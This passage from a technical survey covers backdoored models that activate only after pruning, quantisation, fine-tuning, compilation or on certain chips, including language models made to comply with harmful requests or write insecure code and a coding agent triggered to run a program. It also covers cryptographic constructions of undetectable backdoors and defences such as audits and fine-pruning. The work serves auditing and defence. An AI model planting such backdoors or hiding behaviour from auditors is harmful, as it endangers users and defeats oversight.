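Pruning also makes unaltered models refuse fewer harmful requests. After SparseGPT pruning in the 2:4 pattern, the original Llama complied with 18.7% of harmful requests and the altered one with 19.3%, so the backdoor added only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who prunes a suspect model should therefore prune a trusted model in the same way and compare the two.

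None of the defences tested on the models that comply with harmful requests was reliable. One was to use 512 harmful requests paired with refusals as the sample text. With SparseGPT at 50%, this reduced compliance from 86.7% to 3.7% in Qwen and to 1% or less in the other two models, but lowered benchmark scores by three to four points. With Wanda, compliance stayed between 86.7% and 93.3%. The sample text probably matters more with SparseGPT because it also uses the text to adjust the remaining weights.

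Another defence was to put back the weights that had kept the behaviour hidden. With Wanda at 50%, restoring exactly the right weights lowered compliance to between 1.3% and 14%. But identifying them requires scores from the original model, and anyone who has the original could use that instead. When the researchers chose the weights using only the altered model, compliance stayed between 35.7% and 75.3%. Further training on a mix of ordinary text and refusals worked within a few steps, but a user has to know which behaviour to train against.

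### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds weights, so different full-precision models can have the same quantised copy. If a format stores values in steps of 0.01, every weight between 0.035 and 0.045 becomes 0.04. A publisher can therefore release a full-precision model that behaves well but whose quantised copy behaves badly. The TrojanMaxxing backdoors, by contrast, worked at full precision, and quantisation sometimes broke them.

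*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) planted behaviours of this kind in image classifiers, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) did so in language models quantised by simple rounding methods. Many people instead use GGUF, a file format whose most popular versions choose a scale for each block of weights to keep the rounding error small. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues found that this extra complexity doesn't protect the user. They altered a single Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights so that it would write insecure code after any of nine types of GGUF quantisation. At full precision, all of the altered model's code passed a security scanner, compared with 71.5% of the original model's. After quantisation, the pass rate was between 11.3% and 44.4%, depending on the type.

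The person who makes a GGUF copy is often an honest volunteer who uploads it for others. Their signature would be genuine, and the hash of their source file would match the publisher's, so provenance checks would find nothing wrong.

Adding random noise to the weights before quantising them restored the original model's level of security in these tests. The right amount of noise differed between models. A standard deviation of 0.001 worked well for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights but began to damage the Llama model, for which a tenth as much was enough.

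### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests, although users often assume that it will learn only what is in the data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared models in which this happens. One of them, a Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests when downloaded and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning also raised the original model's compliance, but only from 4.4% to 24.2%. A user who tested only the fine-tuned model's mathematics would not notice the change.

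*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on an image classifier, whose backdoor also needs a trigger in the picture. The trigger worked on fewer than 1% of pictures before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards, on each of five data sets that the attackers had not used. A trigger search on the downloaded file, before fine-tuning, would have found almost nothing.

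An auditor who doesn't know how users will fine-tune a model can still disturb its weights by quantizing them or adding random noise. Gloaguen and colleagues tried both on a model with 1 billion weights that they had prepared to mention "McDonald" after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model mentioned it in 0.3% of answers at 16 bits, 0.4% at 8 bits and 91.8% at 4 bits. Noise with a norm of 1 in each layer raised the rate to 11.6%, and a norm of 2 raised it to 99.1%.

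Both tests take little compute and require no training. But these figures come from one small model with one planted behaviour, and a publisher who expected the tests could presumably prepare a model to pass them. Anyone who fine-tunes the model can test the result directly. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so testing early can make the full run unnecessary.

### Compilation and differences between chips

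Compiling a model or moving it to another chip can change its results slightly even if every weight stays the same, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations varies. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change the model's answer when two possible answers have almost equal scores.

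*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) described models that are harmless before compilation and have a working backdoor afterwards. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the same for four language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. With the trigger present, the compiled models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on average, while the uncompiled ones gave the correct answer about 93% of the time. The trigger consists of internal vectors, not words, so the tests do not show that an outsider could set off the backdoor by typing.

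In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that one chosen picture received different labels on two chips. Across five Nvidia set-ups, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair that did not compute identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack affects only pictures chosen in advance, and it became ineffective with more than four of them.

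In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security firm CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent with permission to run commands. When the language model behind it ran on a Mac, the Calculator program opened, but when it ran on an Nvidia A100, the agent only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash. The machines treat certain extremely small numbers differently. In a test of 4,096 such numbers, the Mac turned them all to zero, while the A100 computed every one correctly.

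### How much the publisher has to guess

How much these attacks rely on the publisher guessing how each user will run the model varies with the step.

An attacker needs only a rough prediction of which weights pruning will remove. The altered models in the table above showed the behaviour after pruning with three methods at different levels, although the researchers had predicted the mask using different sample text from the text they later pruned with. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights it had to remove for the behaviour to appear. The behaviour also persisted when Qwen was quantised after pruning, with a success rate 85% to 128% of its previous level.

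One file was enough for nine GGUF quantisation types. The same technique had mixed results with two other quantisation methods, HQQ and GPTQ. A small Qwen model still wrote much less secure code after quantisation, but it mentioned "McDonald's" in fewer than 2% of its answers, compared with 40% for GGUF.

Fine-tuning attacks depend much more on the user's choices. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the model with 1 billion weights mentioned "McDonald" in 43.6% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions with settings close to the defaults of a popular training library. The rate fell to 8.8% when the user trained with LoRA and to 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate. These results seem to conflict with the researchers' description of their attack as strongly robust.

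The objection is strongest for compilation and chips. Wang and colleagues give contradictory figures for a second compilation mode. Their tables put the attack's average success rate on the smallest Llama model at 34% or 59%, down from 99.7% in the mode the attack was built for. Möller and colleagues' chip backdoors worked only 10% to 25% of the time when the user ran the model at mixed precision. Changing the number of pictures processed at once stopped some of these backdoors but hardly affected others, so a user can't rely on it as a defence.

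Even for these steps, the publisher doesn't have to guess every user's settings correctly. If 10,000 people download a model and 5% use settings that activate the backdoor, the backdoor reaches 500 users. Popular defaults make the settings easier to guess. For example, *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) considers INT8, FP4 and NF4, which people with limited hardware typically use.

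### The audit rule and what it costs

An auditor should test the exact file that will run, at its final precision, with the same software and on the same kind of chip, and should repeat the tests if any of these change. A new compiler version counts as a change, and so does a cloud provider's move to different chips. CertiK also advises auditing a model where it will run. The auditor should repeat the tests after merging too, because merging changes the weights, although the experiments above did not include it.

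Pruning or quantising a model file changes its hash, so the publisher's hash no longer matches. The auditor should therefore record a new hash for the final version, along with the tools, settings, software versions and chip. Others can then use this record to check whether the audit covers the running system.

A useful test is to send the same prompts to the downloaded model and the final version and look for large differences. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for compiled models. The auditor doesn't need to know the payload in advance, but does need a trusted model that has gone through the same steps to judge how much difference is normal.

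If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt triggers the behaviour with probability p = 4.7%, the lowest rate in the pruning tests, the chance that none of 100 prompts triggers it is less than 1%. Broad changes in behaviour can therefore be detected with few prompts.

Testing time and cost grow with the number of combinations. Suppose a company might use a model at 16 or 4 bits, unpruned or with half the weights removed, and compiled or uncompiled, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. If the test has 1,800 prompts with answers of about 300 tokens, each version generates 540,000 tokens, which takes nine minutes at 1,000 tokens a second. All eight take 72 minutes, or nearly two and a half hours with a trusted model for comparison. On a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour, this costs about $5, not counting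 the time to prepare the versions and judge the answers. A second type of chip would double the versions to 16.

The company should first test the version it plans to use, and then the downloaded file as a baseline. Suppose the planned version is quantized to 4 bits, pruned and compiled. If it behaves differently from the baseline, testing three more versions, each with only one of these changes, can show which change is responsible. The three versions that combine two of the changes can wait until someone wants to use them.

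A hub's operators don't know how people will run a model, so they should begin by testing it in the most common settings, such as 4-bit quantisation and the default pruning options in vLLM. The 4-bit test may also expose a backdoor meant to be activated by fine-tuning.

Testing with ordinary prompts will still miss a backdoor that needs both a processing step and a trigger. In another test by Gloaguen and colleagues, a fine-tuned model mentioned "McDonald" in up to 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained a certain keyword, and in at most 0.4% when it didn't. An auditor therefore has to repeat the trigger search on the final version. The search can take hours for each model, so it makes sense to run it only on the versions that people will use.

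## What cryptography proves about backdoors that cannot be detected

Most claims that a backdoor is stealthy hold only until someone builds a new detector. Since 2022, cryptographers have tried to prove that certain backdoors escape every detector that runs in a reasonable time, including ones not yet invented. Each proof covers particular kinds of model and almost always assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for computers to solve, so an auditor needs to know when those conditions hold.

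### The detection game

The proofs define undetectability through a game. A referee tosses a fair coin and gives the auditor either a clean model or a backdoored one, depending on how the coin lands. The auditor, which can be any algorithm, must say which kind it received. The rules also specify where the clean models come from, such as a certain training procedure. Guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success is the advantage:

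advantage = |2 · Pr[correct answer] − 1|

A detector's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The feature-based detector for Lazarus caught 91.4% of edited models and flagged 9.7% of clean ones, so its advantage was about 0.82.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks towards zero as the model gets larger. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The game has a black-box and a white-box version. In the white-box version, the auditor gets the weights and sometimes the training data.

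These definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor can be undetectable only if the firm's model is about as accurate as a clean one, because otherwise an accuracy test could tell them apart.

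### A backdoor that only a key holder can trigger

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can sign a new message in a practical amount of time. Goldwasser and colleagues used such a scheme to design a backdoor that can be added to any classifier. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

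This backdoor is provably undetectable with black-box access, whatever procedure trained the original model. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The backdoor is also non-replicable, so someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

The theorem rules out a successful search for triggered inputs, even with access to the weights, because the weights contain only the public key. It doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor by inspecting the weights. The signature check is an extra piece of network that runs beside the original classifier, and inspection easily finds it, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

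Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of guarantee to language models. According to a summary by Eggen and colleagues, the work builds cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so that without the key no efficient attacker can find an input that triggers the planted behaviour, even with white-box access. The construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might still recognise from the weights that the model contains something unusual, but prompting the model would not reveal what it does.

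Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can convert a network into another of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. Someone who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

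To hide a backdoor from an auditor who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks in which many of the weights are random anyway. One such method, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. It draws the first layer's weights at random, applies a cosine to each neuron's total, and trains only the last layer. For an input x, the classifier returns the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

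where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ come from training.

A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It looks like ordinary random noise, but the weights bunch into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. When the key holder adds the key to an input, every cosine shifts by about half a cycle and changes sign, so the classifier's answer reverses. For d input values and any fixed ε > 0, the theorem allows a key that alters only about d^ε of them. With 10,000 input values and ε = 1/4, that is about ten, ignoring constants.

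The proof rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Someone receives many random vectors y, each with a number z between 0 and 1, and has to decide between two explanations. Either z is random too, or it is the fractional part of

γ(y·s) + a little noise

for a secret vector s and a fixed scale γ. Anyone who knows s can see the pattern at once. Without it, the task is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of that problem.

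The trainer tampers only with the random number generator, so a client could specify the training data and the algorithm, demand proof that the trainer used both, and still receive a backdoored model. The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, or by having several parties generate them together so that no single party controls the result.

This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. The trigger adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it. The backdoor may also give its owner little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

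### Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second white-box result, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and ReLU activations. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard. (PCA, or principal component analysis, looks for the directions in which data vary most.) Someone receives t lists of d random numbers. Either all the numbers are independent with variance 1, or a few secret positions also share a weak common signal. In symbols, the lists come from

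N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

where v is a secret direction of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, and θ is the strength of the signal.

Suppose each list has 100 numbers, four positions carry the signal equally, and θ = 1. Someone who knows the four positions can add up those numbers in each list and divide by two. The result has a variance of 2 if there is a signal and 1 if there isn't, so a modest number of lists is enough to tell which. Someone who doesn't know the positions can use a computer to try all 3,921,225 sets of four. With 4,096 numbers and 64 secret positions, there are about 10^142 sets, which is too many to try.

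A cheaper test is to look for single positions with unusually high variance. The signal raises the variance of each secret position by θ/k, which is 0.25 in the example. But chance also makes some positions look more variable than others, by an amount of order √(log d / t) for the most extreme of them. The cheap test therefore works when θ is well above

k√(log d / t)

The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing when θ is far below this level and k is at most about √d. The evidence for it comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to determine whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of points in a large random graph. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find such a group if it has fewer than about √n of the graph's n points.

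In the backdoored network, the hidden neurons' weight vectors carry a weak signal along the direction v. The trigger shifts an input along v, which changes the activity of enough neurons to alter the network's answer. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but nobody has proved how fast, so the guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require.

### Building one with ordinary software

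The random Fourier features backdoor was mainly theoretical for four years. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard numerical Python libraries. Their backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a clean model classified 68.4% correctly. The real key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random key of the same kind reversed 48.9%, about what would be expected by chance. After they corrected a parameter they had set too loosely, the real key reversed at least 99.8%.

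The paper then reports six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' outputs. None found a significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the paper also compares two clean models and again finds no difference. But that comparison can only show that the tests don't raise false alarms, not that they would catch a real difference, so the result is weaker evidence of undetectability than the paper suggests.

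The networks were also small, with at most 128 input values, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that CLWE is hard at that size. They showed that someone with ordinary programming skills can build a working version of this backdoor. They also noticed that the key holder adds the same numbers to every triggered input, so an organisation that keeps its input logs might spot the repetition even if the model looks clean.

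### Hiding from unlimited computing power

The results above assume that the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this assumption for one class of deep networks. The network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and its first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Ordinary ReLU layers fail this last condition because they turn every negative number into zero, but a common variant called leaky ReLU can satisfy it.

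They measure detectability by the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any algorithm can have, however long it runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this distance is at most

√(m/n)

If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, the bound on a test's advantage in detecting the backdoor is about 0.1. An efficient test reaches an advantage of this order, so the backdoor isn't perfectly hidden, but more computing power would do little to help detect it.

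Unlike the others, this backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone slip an altured image past a matching system. It does not let the owner choose a label. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can find input pairs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

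### What program obfuscation adds

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed such an obfuscator, and its security rests on well-studied assumptions.

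In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to combine the advantages of the 2022 constructions. Their backdoor works with any training procedure, stays hidden from an auditor who has all the weights, and is non-replicable. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The researchers extended the idea to language models, but a prompt has no least significant digits to alter, so this version also needs a tool for hiding a message in natural-looking text.

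Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that obfuscation alone would not make their signature backdoor undetectable to someone reading the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what counts as a clean model. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, for example to protect trade secrets, so the game compares an obfuscated clean model with an obfuscated backdoored one.

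The theorem is easy to avoid at present because a buyer can refuse a model that arrives as an obfuscated circuit. Obfuscating a network here means converting it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscating the circuit, and turning the result back into a network. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own purely theoretical. Refusing these models would become harder if obfuscation became efficient and developers used it routinely.

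### Sparse Backdoor: a theorem for pretrained classifiers

The models that people download usually have several trained layers and no obfuscation. Choudhary and colleagues set out to prove undetectability for image classifiers of this kind. These have an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each label. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only neurons in the fully connected layers. It adds random noise to all the weights of each changed neuron, plus a component along a secret direction. The trigger is a faint pattern that shifts the encoder's output in that direction, and the changed layers turn this shift into a higher score for the attacker's label.

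The 2022 proof relies on comparing backdoored random weights with clean random weights. This comparison isn't possible for a pretrained model, because nobody knows the distribution its weights came from. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define their own class of clean models, made by adding the noise but not the secret component to the original classifier. The auditor must distinguish these noisy, harmless models from the backdoored ones.

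For one layer, let d be the number of inputs, t the number of changed neurons, k the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, and θ the variance of the secret component divided by that of the noise. The theorem says that if sparse PCA is hard, the number of changed layers is fixed, and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / t) in each of them, then for every efficient detector G

|Pr[G flags a backdoored model] − Pr[G flags a noisy clean model]| → 0

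as the layers get wider.

The proof turns any successful detector into a solution to sparse PCA. It takes t lists from the sparse PCA problem, scales them, and adds one list to the weights of each neuron that the attack would change. The result is exactly a noisy clean model if the lists are pure noise, and exactly a backdoored model if they carry a signal. A detector that can tell the two models apart can therefore tell whether the lists carry a signal, which solves sparse PCA. For several layers, the proof adds the backdoor one layer at a time and sums the detector's small advantages over guessing at each step.

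The noisy models also have to be harmless, which is why the theorem has a margin condition. A classifier's margin on a picture is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If the top two scores are 7 and 5, the margin is 2, and the same label still scores highest after noise that moves every score by less than 1. The theorem requires a margin of at least some γ on nearly all inputs, and noise weak enough to move the scores by less than γ/2.

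In the experiments, the noisy models agreed with the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test pictures, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.24 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues sometimes write that the noise preserves the answer on every input, but the margin condition covers only inputs from the normal input distribution, which excludes triggered pictures. However, they tested the triggers on the noisy models and found almost the same response as in the originals, so the noise evidently didn't create a backdoor.

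### What the experiments found

The tests used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on three data sets. Each figure in the table is the average of ten runs. The last column gives the attack success rate after 20 rounds of fine-tuning the fully connected layers on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set.

| Data set and model | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
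|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
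| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack worked best on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, its success rate varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. The trigger alone accounts for some of the success, since it made the unaltered ConvNet assign the attacker's label to 28.6% of house-number pictures.

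Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two of the nine cases and hardly affected it in three. It can also mislead a user who watches only clean accuracy into thinking that it has repaired the model. After one round, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's clean accuracy had risen from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original's 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models in each of the nine cases. The mean advantage was 0.12, which overstates their performance because the calculation ignores which group a detector flagged more often. Neural Cleanse, for instance, flagged about 33% of the backdoored models and 34% of the clean ones. If cases in which a detector did worse than guessing are counted as negative, the mean falls to about 0.05. UNICORN had some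 success, with an advantage of 0.50 in two of the nine cases.

All three detectors search for triggers, and none looks for outliers among the weights, as the detectors for Lazarus do. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether weight inspection would detect Sparse Backdoor, and the paper relies on the theorem for that.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes what happens as layers grow without limit. It gives no figure for a layer of any particular size, and Choudhary and colleagues explain that it can't until someone finds an explicit rate for the planted clique problem. The advantage could eventually approach zero, as the theorem guarantees, and still be large at 512 inputs, the size of the layer in their ResNet-18.

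The experiments suggest that an accuracy test has a large advantage at this size, although it should fail at large enough sizes, like any other efficient algorithm. The backdoored ResNet-18 for house numbers scored 85.2% on average, while the noisy clean version scored 94.3% and varied by only about 0.3 points between repetitions. Anyone who knows roughly what accuracy to expect could tell most of these backdoored models from clean ones. The same applies to many of the other ConvNet and ResNet-18 models, but not to the ViT models, whose accuracy barely changed.

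The attacks that worked in the experiments also planted a much stronger signal than the theorem covers at the same size. For 512 inputs and ten changed neurons, √(log d / t) is about 0.79, so the proof requires θ to be well below 0.79k. According to the paper's own figures, the signal in ResNet-18 was more than 500 times that level. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k did not increase with layer width across their three architectures, which is compatible with the theorem's condition. But any finite set of measurements is compatible with a condition about the limit. Nobody has shown that a backdoor weak enough for the theorem would still work.

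The proof and the tests also differ in how the direction is chosen. Sparse PCA assumes a secret direction that the auditor can't predict, but in the experiments the direction came from optimising a trigger for the particular encoder. Choudhary and colleagues reason that different starting points lead to different directions, which is plausible, but they don't prove that an auditor who runs the same optimisation learns nothing useful.

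Eggen and colleagues also criticize the choice of clean models, objecting that a classifier with added noise is no longer a naturally occurring model. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that this doesn't matter, because the noisy model behaves like the original and any sound detector should pass it. A detector that can't tell the noisy model from a backdoored one must either miss the backdoor or wrongly flag a harmless model.

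That answer is right about detectors, but a buyer can keep out the backdoor without detecting it, by rejecting every model with unexplained noise. This rule has an advantage of zero in the game because it also rejects the harmless noisy models. In practice, it rejects few harmless models if honest suppliers rarely add noise to a few layers of a finished model. Suppliers who have a good reason to add noise, such as destroying data that someone may have stored in the weights, can explain what they did and provide the original model.

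An auditor with the original weights has an even easier task. In the proof, having them doesn't help the auditor win the game, because after subtracting them the auditor still has to tell pure noise from noise that contains a faint signal. But the subtraction shows that the weights were changed, as it would for any edit. And at the strengths used in the experiments, the signal would not be faint. The published ratio for ResNet-18 implies that the secret direction should account for about 95% of the squared difference in the changed neurons on average, so a singular value decomposition would reveal it immediately.

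The theorem matters most when a dishonest developer trained the model and no clean version exists. It applies only to networks that end in fully connected layers, and the experiments cover only small images. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text or speech. Eggen and colleagues study a related backdoor in ResNet-18 and ViT classifiers when the auditor has no clean model, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

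### When the defender wins

All these games ask the auditor to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger at the moment it arrives. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
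2. The referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method and can change the function in any way the rules allow.

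The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that already had a backdoor at that trigger and "plant" the new one by moving it elsewhere. The clean and backdoored cases would then look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, the best possible probability of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A rule that says "yes" to every number above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give a single number either label but can never accept 3 and reject 5. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, so that the backdoor affects very few inputs relative to the flexibility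 of the class.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from examples. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the output. The prediction therefore tends to match the original function, and a disagreement with the suspect function suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

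If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs. With enough votes, the proof guarantees the defender at least a 99.8% chance of winning. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for the theorem to guarantee a similar chance.

The general strategy takes exponential time, so it isn't a practical defence. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also found that defence is much quicker than learning for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attacker needs a long series of questions to change the answer on very few inputs, so the defender can reject inputs that take unusually many. If inputs are uniformly random and a tree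 has 1,000 end points, fewer than one input in 1,000 needs 20 questions or more.

The guarantee does not extend to all circuits. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size, even when the trigger is random. The attacker obfuscates the function and reverses its answer on a single input. A large enough neural network can imitate such a circuit, so the result also applies to neural networks in the worst case. It is not known whether networks produced by ordinary training are easier to defend.

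The assumption that triggers are random also poorly describes an attacker who picks a convenient phrase or picture patch. This kind of defence would suit a company that monitors inputs to a running model better than a buyer who has only the model file.

Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data face a stricter limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they can't easily plant a trigger condition that no efficient defender can reconstruct. Training that teaches a model the condition from labelled examples is itself a method of learning the condition, so a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and expect the same error rates. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

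Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When the secret made the condition a recognised hard problem in cryptography, neither did better than chance.

The result doesn't cover sparse edits, Sparse Backdoor or tampering with random numbers, because these put information into the weights in other ways. It also requires examples of triggered inputs. A buyer who has just downloaded a model has none, but a company that has recorded attacks on its own system may have enough.

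## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even a backdoor that nobody can detect may be removable. The user changes the model in a way that should disable any backdoor it might have, and keeps the changed model if it still does its ordinary job. Most removal methods start from a guess about how a backdoor's neurons differ from the rest, then delete or retrain the neurons that fit the guess.

### Fine-pruning

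*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the best-known method, relies on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs.

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron and measure accuracy on clean inputs. Repeat with the next one.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen beforehand.
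4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data, which also recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Suppose a layer has six neurons, A to F, ordered by their activity on clean inputs, and the user will accept a loss of up to two percentage points. The user can see the results in the second and fourth columns of this table, but not the other two, because they depend on the unknown trigger.

| Neuron removed | Activity, clean inputs | Activity, triggered inputs | Accuracy afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
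|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 95.0% | 100% |
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% | 100% |
| B | 0.01 | 3.20 | 95.0% | 3% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.14 | 94.2% | 3% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.62 | 89.0% | 3% |

Removing D lowers accuracy too much, so the user puts it back and fine-tunes the network with D, E and F in place. Neuron B carried the backdoor, but the user never learns this. Removing B had no visible effect, so the user has to keep removing neurons until accuracy drops.

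Liu and colleagues tested the method on three networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The triggers were, respectively, a pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a sticky note. Pruning alone, with a loss of about 4% in accuracy, reduced attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on signs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

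They then tried to defeat their own pruning defence by training backdoors that used the same neurons as ordinary inputs. Pruning no longer helped. In face recognition, it reduced accuracy to below 23% before it weakened the backdoor at all. In speech recognition, pruning enough to reduce attack success to 13% also lowered accuracy by 55%.

This is why the defense combines pruning with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because neurons that are inactive on clean data get no updates. A backdoor that shares its neurons with ordinary inputs loses this protection, since fine-tuning does update those neurons. An attacker can evade either pruning or fine-tuning, but evading both is harder. The table shows attack success for the original backdoors and for those designed to resist pruning.

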